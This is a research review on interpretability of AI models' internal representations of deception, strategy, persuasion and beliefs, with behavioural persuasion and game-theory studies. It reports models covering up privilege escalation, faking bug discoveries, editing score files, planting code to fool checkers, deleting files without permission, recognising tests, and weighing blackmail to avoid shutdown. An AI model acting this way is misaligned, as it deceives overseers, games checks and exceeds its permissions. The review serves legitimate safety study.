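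The workspace also has room for very few unrelated ideas. As Sonnet 4.5 read a list of random words, only about six appeared in the readings at any one point, across all layers combined. With a list of 80 animals, nearly all the names appeared once the model had read only the first few, apparently because it was representing the category through the names of its members. When the list changed to colours, most of the animals disappeared after a single word.

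Readable content appeared from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. Earlier readings were mostly noise, and later ones showed the token the model was about to write. To check the lower boundary without the J-lens, the researchers fed the model blends of two country names. In the early layers, the activations reflected the proportions of the blend. From about the 38% mark, they were close to those for one country or the other and switched sharply between them as the proportions changed.

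Some attention heads seem to specialise in passing this content along. The researchers switched off the 1% of heads in these layers that best copied J-lens vectors from one token to later ones. The model then reported a concept they had planted in its activations 9% of the time, down from 54%. Its most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions in ordinary text.

Post-training changes what the workspace holds. In one example, a user says "all my pain is gone" after taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose. At the word "is", the finished assistant's J-lens readings included "unsafe" and "dangerous", while its base model's included only words like "pain" and "feels". With a safe dose, the assistant's readings included "safely". A list made from the base model's contents would miss this early assessment of the dose, even though the base model may later give similar advice.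 In Anthropic's safety tests, the assistant's readings have also included words such as "leverage" and "fake".

The researchers also tried to change the workspace through training. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on reflections that drew on ethical principles. In later tests without interruptions or requests to reflect, its average score for dishonestly reporting its own work fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Deleting 176 J-lens vectors for words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, so most of the change depended on those vectors.

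### Replications on other models

Anthropic asked Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, for a public review. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda (2026) says the evidence persuaded him that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results, and that the J-lens usefully approximates it. He was not convinced of every detail about the memory's structure and gave no strong opinion on the comparison with the brain. He and two junior colleagues repeated many of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using a J-lens built from 25 passages.

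| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| English words behind answers in other languages | Replicated, for both readings and swaps |
| The correct word behind a misspelling | Replicated |
| The unnamed theme of a short passage | Low scores, but related words ranked high; Nanda counts this as a success |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Reporting a chosen item after a swap | Weak effect in the expected direction |
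| Distinct bands of layers | Less clear, with four or five bands |
| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step |
| Planned rhymes | Failed |
| Multi-step arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda concludes that the core claims replicated. But the clearest successes involve translating or correcting a word, and the experiments that most clearly require multi-step reasoning failed or gave ambiguous results. He suspects that his two-step examples were too easy and that pairs such as France and Paris were too closely related. Gurnee and colleagues ruled out this explanation for Claude. He thinks mistakes in the experiments or a weaker model could explain the other failures.

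The replication also found that Qwen's single Chinese tokens for phrases such as "what does it mean" appeared in the readings when a sentence was ambiguous. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", Qwen normally explained the pun. When the researchers pushed its activations away from those tokens, it praised the nutritional value of eggs. The result is preliminary, because they chose the prompts by hand and deleting the tokens had little effect. Still, the readings pointed to a representation of "what does this mean" that nobody had been looking for, whereas a probe can find only what researchers test for.

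A small independent test on GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, gave a worse result. In the version with 124 million parameters, the J-lens was worse than the logit lens at predicting the model's next token in all 11 layers tested. In the version with 355 million, it was worse in 22 of 23 layers and practically tied in the other. This is weak evidence against the workspace, because Gurnee and colleagues had also found the J-lens worst at predicting Claude's next token and did not design it for that. A more troubling result is that the J-lens was also worse at predicting tokens further ahead, and in the larger version the gap grew with distance. But the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, and the test did not cover unspoken intermediate steps or include any swaps.

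Other tests suggest that the method works on models not much larger than that. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) covers 19 open models with between 410 million and 14 billion parameters. In 18 of them, adding a word's J-lens vector halfway through the layers made that word the top choice among 1,500 candidates for at least 92% of the words tested. This confirms that the vectors make a model more likely to say particular words, but not that the model reasons with them. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) gives an example of an unspoken concept in an open model. The text described "the heavy thud of a boot connecting with a sphere" without using the word "ball". At a middle layer, the J-lens gave the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens gave fragments of punctuation.

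### What the lens misses

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the J-lens can name only concepts that fit in a single token. "Prompt injection", the trick of hiding instructions in text that a model reads, shows up as two words. "The lowest price this seller would accept" might not show up at all. Some readings make no sense, and the researchers have not measured how often that happens. They also cannot predict which tasks will use the workspace or explain how a concept gets into it. They do not think J-lens monitoring is enough to catch every harmful plan.

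A list of words also doesn't show how the concepts are related. The readings could include "buyer", "seller" and "bluff" whether the buyer or the seller was bluffing. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tested whether lens readings show who plays which role, and found that they reflect what the model would report about the roles, not how it internally ties each role to a person. This is a particular problem for monitoring because a harmless and a harmful situation may involve the same concepts.

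The early layers may hold more than the J-lens shows. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* describes a modified version, the R-lens, that reduces the errors that build up when researchers calculate effects back through many layers. In a question about the capital of the country sushi comes from, the R-lens showed "Japan" on the word "sushi" at layer 2, while the J-lens first showed it at layer 14. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models tested, but on most of the others, deleting its directions for the intermediate steps reduced accuracy on two-step questions much more than deleting the J-lens directions did. So the early layers appear empty at least partly because of the J-lens's errors. The deletion results are also better evidence than Nanda's swaps that open models use intermediate steps, though they come from only 30 questions.

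Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a further refinement, the J++ lens. They sort the activations at each layer into clusters, calculate a separate Jacobian for each cluster, and learn which clusters give poor readings and should be discarded. They report that the J++ lens finds intermediate steps more reliably than either the J-lens or the R-lens, but call the result preliminary.

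Natural language autoencoders avoid the single-word limit by describing an activation in sentences. One network turns the activation $h$ into text, and another tries to reconstruct it from the text alone. With $D$ for the first network and $R$ for the second, training aims to make

$$\lVert h - R(D(h)) \rVert^2$$

small, so the text has to carry the information needed to rebuild the activation. The method needs no question in advance and can express relationships, such as which side is bluffing. It costs much more than the J-lens, however, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that the descriptions may include details that are not in the activation at all. A description is therefore only tentative evidence of presence, and it takes a separate intervention to test whether the model uses what it describes.

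## Internal representations of strategy, deception and persuasion

Researchers have found representations inside language models connected with strategy, deception, persuasion, emotion and other people's beliefs. For beliefs and emotions, changing a representation has changed the model's answers or actions. For persuasion and much of strategy, researchers have seen only that a representation is active at the relevant moment. Many of these models had been through post-training, which makes it harder to tell what they learned from pretraining.

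### Leverage in a blackmail test

Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to safety tests of Anthropic's models. The J-lens lists the words an activation disposes a model to say. In one test in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant. The emails contain evidence of an executive's affair and announce that the same executive plans to shut down the assistant later that day. As the model read about the affair, before it had written anything, the J-lens readings included "leverage", "blackmail" and "scandal". At the shutdown announcement, they included "threat", "survival" and "preservation". Just before the model's turn to write, they included "leverage", "threatening" and "murder".

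Sonnet 4.5 did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. But "fake" and "fictional" had also appeared in the readings, so the researchers checked whether recognising the test affected the result. They deleted the J-lens vectors for 28 such words and word fragments. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. It still declined on ethical grounds in the large majority of runs.

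This intervention shows that recognising the test influenced the model's behaviour, but because the researchers left the strategy words alone, it does not show whether "leverage" also had an influence. Any model that predicts text well should connect an affair and a threatened shutdown with blackmail, whether or not it attempts blackmail itself. A more direct test would delete "leverage" and "blackmail" as well and count how many of the 13 attempts remained.

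Readings from the pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6 are closer to the model's own actions. In one test, the model failed to find a bug in some code and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared at the comma where its text changed course, and "fake" appeared on the verb "add", before the model had written any word related to deception. In another test, it was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. "Manipulation" appeared as it typed the false figures. The readings fit what the model was doing, but they are selected examples, and the researchers did not intervene on the representations.

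### Unspoken strategy in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) reports the company's tests of that model. Researchers picked out sparse-autoencoder features for concepts such as deception and cheating, then searched transcripts from the model's post-training for moments when those features were unusually active. A "strategic manipulation" feature became active while the model was searching a file system for information about how its task would be scored, and the model eventually found the grading criteria.

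In rare cases, early versions of the model broke a rule and then covered it up. One version lacked permission to edit some files, so it wrote code that would run with privileges it was not supposed to have, and designed the code to disable itself afterwards. The model wrote in a code comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean. Features for strategic manipulation and concealment were active at the time. An activation verbaliser, a model trained to describe activations in sentences, produced the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection" for this step.

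Another version accidentally saw the answer to its task in database records it had been told not to read. It submitted that answer but widened the confidence interval so that the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight". The model wrote this phrase in its reasoning, so anyone reading the transcript could have caught the deception without looking inside the model.

In the best example of unspoken strategy, the model was told to complete a task without macros but used them anyway, and it put an unused variable called "No_macro_used", set to "True", at the top of its script. It wrote nothing about being graded, but the verbaliser described the variable as a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". Anthropic warns that the verbaliser's output can include made-up details, and it did not test whether this hidden reasoning affected what the model wrote. Anthropic did not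 see the cover-ups in the final version of Mythos Preview. In a summary of its tests of the later Mythos 5, it reports that the model still sometimes takes reckless actions and that its internals indicate awareness that these actions are transgressive.

Anthropic researchers altered the internal features of Mythos Preview in a case where it had searched a computer's memory for login credentials. When they suppressed a feature for "unsafe and risky code", the model did not consider the memory search and used ordinary methods. When they amplified it, the model also searched memory less, but because it more often declared the task unsafe and refused. The feature seems to represent both the risky action and the idea that it is wrong. In some other settings, moderate amplification made misbehaviour more common and strong amplification made it less common. Knowing that such a feature is active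 is therefore not enough to predict what the model will do.

### Emotions and destructive actions

Anthropic's 2026 work on emotion provided another set of directions to test. Researchers obtain an "emotion vector" by comparing a model's activations on stories about characters who feel a given emotion with its activations on other stories. Gurnee and colleagues report that Sofroniew and colleagues found that a model uses the same directions whether the emotion belongs to the user, a third person or the assistant. The vectors therefore do not show whose emotion the model is representing, or whether the model feels anything.

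For the Mythos Preview system card, researchers collected transcripts of coding sessions in which an early version of the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. They cut each transcript off just before that action and let the model continue while they added different vectors to its activations. Vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made it deliberate less and act destructively more often. Vectors for frustration, paranoia and personality traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist" had the opposite effect.

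The same pattern appeared without steering. Positive emotion vectors were more active before destructive actions than before harmless pauses for thought in similar transcripts. Because the observations and the intervention agree, this is stronger evidence than the readings of "leverage". The pattern was also hard to predict from the labels, since a researcher looking for the causes of reckless behaviour might well have started with "anger" and ignored "relaxed".

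### What other people believe

A good bargainer needs to separate what a seller believes from what is true, because a seller who wrongly believes her bicycle is worthless will accept a low offer. Psychologists test this ability with false-belief stories. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk while Noor is busy.

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral-7B-Instruct such stories, each followed by a statement like "The milk pitcher contains oat milk". They trained linear probes on each attention head to predict whether the statement was true and whether the character would believe it. Many heads carried information about whether the statement was true. A smaller group in the middle layers also carried information about the character's belief, which the probes predicted with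 over 80% accuracy.

The researchers then pushed the activations in the direction for "the character believes this, but it is false". The model's accuracy on false-belief questions rose from 33% to 66%, while pushing them in a random direction left it at 33%. Accuracy on stories in which the character was right fell from 95% to 85%. But the share of stories for which the model answered both versions correctly rose from 31% to 58%, so the intervention made it better at telling false beliefs from true ones.

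In DeepSeek-7B, the other model tested, the intervention raised false-belief accuracy from 47% to 74%, but the share of stories for which it answered both versions correctly rose only from 37% to 38%. The intervention seems mainly to have made the model more likely to answer that characters were mistaken. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites evidence that representations of other people's beliefs improve with model size but also change with prompt details that should not matter.

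Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out how a larger model retrieves a character's belief. In their stories, two characters each filled a container with a drink, such as beer or coffee. Llama-3-70B-Instruct labelled each character, container and drink by order of appearance. When a question named a character and a container, the model used their labels to find the label of the matching drink, then used that label to look back at the drink itself.

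The researchers checked this by copying activations from a second story, in which the characters appeared in the opposite order and the drinks were different. The original answer was "coffee" and the second story's answer was "tea". When they copied activations from layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer". The copied activations carried the label "first drink", which the model used to look up the first drink in the original story. Copying activations from after layer 56 produced "tea", because by then they contained the drink itself. "Beer" was not the answer to either story, so it is hard to explain without something like the proposed mechanism.

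*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) tested base models with even simpler texts, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." It found one small part of the activations that stores a colour and another, at the question, that selects whether the model answers with Anna's belief or with reality. Changing the stored colour affected answers about belief and reality roughly equally, so that part does not itself mark the colour as a belief. Changing the selector switched the model between the two answers already in the text.

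The same storage also held beliefs that the model had to infer from what a character had seen. Directions trained to control stated beliefs also controlled inferred ones, and vice versa, with 74% to 97% of their usual effect. Changing whom the character had seen changed the inferred belief in 99% of cases.

These interventions show that models use representations of characters' beliefs. But the stories are only a few sentences long and usually make clear who saw what. In a real negotiation, a seller's beliefs may be vague, change from message to message, or have to be inferred from hints. None of these experiments tested whether a model tracks the beliefs of a user it is talking to.

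### Deception and false alarms

Anthropic also tried the J-lens on models that researchers had trained to misbehave. One had learned to cheat on coding tasks. The researchers gave it 40 ordinary coding requests, such as writing a program to validate credit-card numbers, and made each answer begin with "I". At that word, the readings often included "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", even when the request offered no chance to cheat. A comparison model's readings contained almost no such words.

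Another model had a hidden aim of pleasing the automated graders used in training by exploiting their supposed biases. The J-lens showed "reward" and "bias" in this model on all kinds of prompts, including neutral questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", but never in a comparison model. The logit lens showed neither word. In both cases the J-lens revealed something about the model's training that its answers did not. However, the researchers did not delete the words to see whether the model would behave differently.

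The researchers did run such a test on words for honesty, using the version of Claude Haiku 4.5 that they had trained to give ethical reflections when interrupted. In 100 role-plays, the model's instructions contained a hidden deceptive aim, such as exaggerating a client's legal risk to increase the bill. Training had reduced the average deception score from 0.38 to 0.05. Deleting 63 J-lens vectors for words about ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.23 and the original model's from 0.38 to 0.48. Representations of honesty therefore reduced deception in both models, although much of the benefit of training remained after the deletion.

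Looking for deception with linear probes takes less computation, because probes can reuse activations that the model has already computed. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) note in *How Do LLMs Persuade?* that a few hundred examples have been enough to train useful probes, and cite work on strategic deception by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. False alarms are a harder problem. Suppose one transcript in 10,000 is deceptive, and a probe catches every deceptive transcript but also flags 1% of the honest ones. Among a million transcripts, it would flag 100 deceptive ones and about 10,000 honest ones, so 99% of its alarms would be false.

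Anthropic faced a similar problem when it searched the Mythos Preview transcripts. It flagged a transcript if a feature's peak activation was in the top 1% relative to a calibration set. Researchers then had to discard groups of transcripts in which the model was only reading about the concept, or writing fiction in which a character mentioned it. A model needs to represent deception to write a good detective story, so a deception feature can work properly and still flag a transcript in which the model isn't deceiving anyone.

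Two methods can also disagree about the same model. Anthropic built a linear probe to detect when a model recognises that it is being tested. The probe was noisy and correlated only weakly with the activation verbaliser, so at least one of them must often be wrong. The verbaliser flagged signs of test recognition in only 7 of about 2,700 turns from everyday coding sessions, which suggests that it gives few false alarms on routine work. Anthropic cautions that the rate could be higher in high-stakes conversations, where an alarm would matter most.

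### Persuasion, personality and tactics

Jaipersaud and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama-3.2-3B to detect whether the listener in a conversation was persuaded, what personality the listener had, and whether the persuader appealed to logic, emotion or credibility. They trained the probes on about 100 examples of each class, written by GPT-4o, and tested them on two other sets of conversations, one written by GPT models and one in which people asked each other to donate to charity.

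The charity conversations lasted about 20 turns. The persuasion probe predicted donations most accurately around the middle, when listeners usually said whether they would give. In one failed appeal, its estimate fell sharply when the listener wrote "I just can't see doing that". It rose again near the end, at "Have a nice day!", so the probe was partly responding to friendliness. In the conversations written by GPT models, listeners usually decided in the last turn or two, and the probe's accuracy rose sharply there.

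The researchers compared the probes with asking Llama or GPT-4.1 Nano about the listener's personality, and no method was best for every trait. Early in the charity conversations, low estimates of agreeableness or high estimates of neuroticism identified many of the listeners who would not donate, but high estimates of agreeableness did not reliably identify those who would.

The probe's results on tactics were hard to check because the labels were uncertain. GPT-4 and a human annotator agreed only modestly on which tactic a persuader was using, with a score of 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers therefore compared the probe's results with GPT-4.1 Nano's. The probe's results were closer to GPT-4.1 Nano's than Llama's own answers were, and they showed credibility as the most common appeal, in line with an earlier study of the charity conversations.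 The probe therefore approximates another model's judgement fairly well, but that judgement may not be correct.

All these findings are correlations, because the researchers did not change any activations. Llama was reading other people's conversations, not trying to persuade anyone. The probe results suggest that Llama's activations carry information about how a listener is reacting, but not that a model uses this information to choose its arguments. The probes linked extraverted listeners with emotional appeals in both collections. To test whether a model acts on this link, a researcher could change a persuading model's representation of the listener from introverted to extraverted and see whether it switched to emotional appeals.

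### What comes from pretraining

Whatever researchers find in a base model must have come from pretraining. The separation of belief from reality has the strongest evidence of this kind, because Steele and colleagues controlled it in base versions of Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2. The workspace is also present before post-training, according to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the J-lens research. When the base and final versions of Mythos Preview read the same text, the emotion vectors were about as active in both. But Anthropic steered only post-trained versions, so it has not shown that these vectors affect a base model's actions in the same way.

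A base model can contain a mechanism without using it well. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, gave false-belief stories to saved checkpoints of OLMo 2 and Pythia. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters did better than chance overall, and only late in pretraining. Even then, they handled false beliefs correctly only if the text used a word such as "thinks". When the text only described where the character looked for an object, they did worse than chance. Post-training improved the 13-billion-parameter model most on these harder stories.

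*From Emergence to Control* (2025) describes a similar gap in self-reflection, where a model stops to reconsider its reasoning. The base model rarely reflected in its output, but its activations clearly distinguished reflective from unreflective passages. The model had learned this distinction during pretraining, and later training made reflection more common.

Models presumably learn about strategy and persuasion in pretraining, because it would be surprising if a model read millions of novels, news reports and sales letters without learning about leverage. But this has not been observed in a base model here. The readings of "leverage" and the "strategic manipulation" feature come from post-trained models, and Jaipersaud and colleagues did not compare a base model with a post-trained one. Prakash and colleagues likewise found their mechanism in post-trained models, although the results on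 base models make an earlier origin likely.

Post-training changes whose point of view the representations reflect. Gurnee and colleagues gave a base model and its finished assistant nine messages in which a user mentioned a recent death while asking for practical help. Both models expressed sympathy in their replies. Words such as "sorry" and "grief" ranked higher in the assistant's readings while it was still processing the message, whereas the base model tended to represent them only once it was writing the reply. The base model already had a representation of grief, and post-training made the assistant's likely reaction more prominent earlier.

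Post-training can also produce a reaction that the assistant leaves out of its answer. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between options such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then forced it to begin its answer with the option it normally rejected. "BUT", in capitals, appeared strongly in the readings, and far more than in the base model's. Yet in 88% of cases the assistant went on to argue for the forced choice.

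Anthropic took transcripts in which Mythos Preview had misbehaved, cut them off just before the misbehaviour, and had both the base model and the final model continue them. The final model cheated on tasks and exceeded its instructions more often than the base model, but it was modestly less likely to deceive or conceal. The transcripts may have contained hints of the misbehaviour, which a base model would tend to follow, so the base model's results don't measure only what it learned in pretraining.

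Training on text alone can also change these representations after pretraining. The model that cheated on coding tasks first trained on artificial documents describing ways to cheat, and was then rewarded for its coding. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" already appeared at the start of its answers before it received any rewards. The rewards made these words more common, and later safety training made them less common but didn't eliminate them. This is direct evidence that text about deception can affect how a model represents its own answers, although these documents were far more concentrated than anything in an ordinary training corpus.

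### Shared parts instead of a strategy module

Studies have found parts of models that serve many purposes, including harmless ones, but no single "strategy" or "persuasion" module that researchers could remove or switch off. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, tested whether models handle beliefs separately from other departures from reality. They used sentences about a cup that was blue in reality but green in a painting, a dream, a film, the past or someone's belief. In three families of models with about 3 billion parameters, directions trained to control one kind of context also controlled the others, far better than random directions did.

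A model may therefore use much the same machinery to track a swindle victim's false belief as it uses to track the colour of a flower in a portrait. Damaging that machinery to prevent manipulation would probably also make the model worse at fiction, history and hypothetical questions. Steele and colleagues found some finer distinctions between the contexts, so a narrower intervention might be possible, but belief did not stand out from the other contexts.

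Strategic behaviour also depends on representations that nobody would list under strategy, such as the emotion vectors that affect whether a model stops to think. Anthropic found that the effects of individual features in Mythos Preview often changed during post-training, which made it hard to explain changes in behaviour by changes in how active the features were. A feature labelled "strategic manipulation" in one version of a model might therefore need a different label in the next, even if it still responded to the same text.

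## Behavioural tests of strategy and persuasion

Researchers can also test a model's behaviour by having it argue with people or play games against opponents. These tests work on commercial models whose parameters are secret, and they measure outcomes people care about, such as changed opinions, donations and wins. But researchers can seldom tell from a result alone how the model achieved it, or whether the ability came from pretraining or later training.

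### What makes a model persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 adults in the UK and 707 political issues. Each participant rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that had instructions to argue for one side, and rated it again. The researchers compared the second ratings with those of a control group who had no persuasive conversation. The average difference was 9.4 points. They also measured how much various changes added:

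| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in pretraining, with the same post-training | 1.8 |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o (March 2025 against August 2024) | 3.5 |
| A reward model that picks the most persuasive reply, on open models | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the listener | 0.4 |

The effect of computation on persuasiveness is the best evidence about pretraining. The researchers gave open base models of different sizes identical post-training, so the gains in persuasiveness must have come from pretraining. Among commercial models, whose post-training varied, size did not reliably predict persuasiveness. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size, yet they differed in persuasiveness by more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation. *Frontier AI Risk Management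 Framework in Practice* (2026) reports a strong correlation between a model's general capability and its success at persuasion, but post-training also affects general capability.

The reward model shows how the two stages can work together. The researchers trained it on earlier conversations to predict changes of opinion, then had it choose among at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, at least matching the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. The reward model did not change Llama's parameters, so Llama could already write the more persuasive replies but did not reliably produce them on its own.

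Each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between the trial's conditions. Fact-checking rated 81% of all claims as accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims seem to have been a by-product of the attempt to persuade rather than a cause of its success, because when the researchers told a large Llama model to invent information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive.

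The small effect of personal information seems to conflict with a 2025 experiment by Salvi and colleagues, in which 900 people debated GPT-4 or another person. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 with personal information had 81.2% higher odds of persuading someone than a human without that information. That comparison changes both the persuader and the information, so it does not isolate the effect of personalisation.

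### Models against paid human persuaders

In a newer trial, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*) recruited several kinds of human persuader and offered the best of them cash prizes. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, beat ordinary participants by 8.2 points, the winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6, professional canvassers by 5.9, and elite competitive debaters by 4.6, although the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

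The models' main advantage was speed. A debater typically took 95 seconds to write 54 words, while a model wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it was as persuasive as debaters who had practised against the AI. Participants were poor at spotting falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had made things up barely correlated with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

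The advantage extended to charitable donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a neutral conversation, while talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity raised it by 7 pence. Five to ten months after the political conversations, however, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

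These trials show that models can change people's minds in text conversations. They also suggest a fairly ordinary explanation, which is that models can produce many facts quickly. Models presumably learn most of these facts in pretraining, while prompts and post-training affect how heavily they rely on them.

### Persuasion without working out what the listener believes

A persuader might succeed by finding out what a listener knows and wants, or by producing arguments that work on most people. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, designed a game to distinguish these two methods. The persuader had to get a target to choose a specific one of three proposals by revealing facts about the proposals. The target kept its original choice if the persuader revealed nothing and switched to the wrong proposal if the persuader revealed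 everything, so the persuader had to reveal the right facts for that target.

At first the target was a simple program that answered questions truthfully but never volunteered information and ignored rhetoric. When the persuader could see the program's information and preferences, OpenAI's model o3 won 65% of games and people won 22%. When the persuader had to ask for them, o3 won only 6%, no better than a player who revealed facts at random, and people won 29%. On average, o3 asked fewer questions than people did and revealed about twice as many facts.

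The researchers then replaced the program with people who played the same role. o3 won 51% of games even when it could not see what they knew, compared with 34% for human persuaders, though with fewer than 50 games each, this gap could be due to chance. o3 could persuade people in a way that had not worked on the program. Moore and colleagues think it relies on associations between what people say and what they do, but acknowledge that poor planning or a mismatch with the unhelpful program could also explain its failure with the program.

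This result partly fits the internal evidence about beliefs. In those experiments, models had to retrieve a character's belief from a story that contained the relevant clues, but they did not have to notice that they lacked information and ask for it.

### Choosing what to reveal

Economists have a theory of how much a persuader can gain by controlling information. In Bayesian persuasion, which Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced in 2011, a sender commits in advance to a rule for what to reveal, and the receiver knows the rule. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 30% chance that a bicycle is sound, and will buy it if the chance is at least 50%. If an inspector always reports the truth, she buys 30% of the time. The seller could instead choose an inspector who recommends every sound bicycle and three sevenths of the faulty ones. The chance of a recommendation is then

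$$0.3 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{3}{7} = 0.6$$

and the chance that a recommended bicycle is sound is 0.3/0.6, or exactly 50%. The buyer now buys 60% of the time, although she knows how the inspector works.

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) uses collections of human debates to build tests based on this theory. One model tried to move another towards a given position, and was scored on how much better it did than if the receiver had kept its initial belief. Stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1 gained much more than weaker ones. Reinforcement learning brought a model with only 3 billion parameters to a level comparable with large models, and some of its improvement carried over to receivers it had not trained against.

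The weak point is the receiver, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, because the theory assumes a receiver who updates beliefs correctly. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) later tested several models on evidence from historical London trials and found that the smaller ones, including this one, followed Bayes' rule only loosely. Cheng and You had 45 people check the receiver's reactions, and these generally seemed reasonable. Even so, a model that learns to persuade Llama may be learning to exploit Llama's weaknesses.

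### A game with known payoffs

Games make strategic ability easier to judge because researchers can calculate the best move. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The usual payoffs, with the player's own points first, are:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

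In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the opponent does. If the game repeats, an opponent can punish defection. Suppose the game ends after each round with probability $p$, and the opponent cooperates until the player defects, then defects for ever. Constant cooperation earns 3 points per round for an average of $1/p$ rounds. Constant defection earns 5 points once and 1 point per round after that. Cooperation is at least as good when

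$$\frac{3}{p} \geq 5 + \frac{1-p}{p}, \quad \text{that is, when } p \leq \tfrac{1}{2}$$

With a 10% chance of ending, cooperation earns 30 points on average and defection 14. With a 75% chance, cooperation earns 4 and defection about 5.3.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments with these payoffs, mostly between language models and ten classic strategies. Successful players multiplied from one phase to the next, and unsuccessful ones died out. When the chance of each round being the last was 10%, 25% and 75%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 85%, 77% and 2% of the time, broadly in line with the calculation. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated 88%, 87% and 96% of the time, and died out in the 75% tournament.

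Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that Gemini was reasoning, because memorised answers would be of little use against uncertain endings and unfamiliar opponents. The models' written explanations often mentioned both. But Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and Gemini may have remembered a rule rather than worked one out, since any textbook on the game explains that cooperation depends on the chance of meeting again. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) separately tested models against 240 classic strategies. It found that the models did at least as well as the best of those strategies but adapted more slowly than people when an opponent changed strategy mid-game.

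### Remembering a game or working it out

A better test changes a familiar game so that the remembered answer is wrong. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) does this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Normally a rejection leaves both players with nothing, yet people often reject offers below about a third. In the changed version, the second player receives 40 points for rejecting, and so should reject any offer below 40.

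Bin Tareaf gave 12 open models a fixed series of offers from 10 to 50 points. Only R1-Distill, the one model specially trained to reason, consistently switched from rejecting to accepting at 40. Qwen3-32B rejected offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37. Its threshold matched what people do in the ordinary game, which suggests that it had memorised the human result. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points when it could have had 40. The Qwen3 models' optional reasoning mode was off, so these results may underestimate them.

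Removing a game's name can have a similar effect. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, found that Qwen3.5-9B answered questions about textbook games perfectly. They then gave it unnamed tables of random payoffs and asked for a strategy for each player such that neither could gain much by switching. When they counted the best of four attempts, the model succeeded on 34% of games with two options per player, 18% with three and 2% with five. Simply picking the option with the best worst case succeeded on 72% of the two-option games. Showing the model solved examples made its answers worse.

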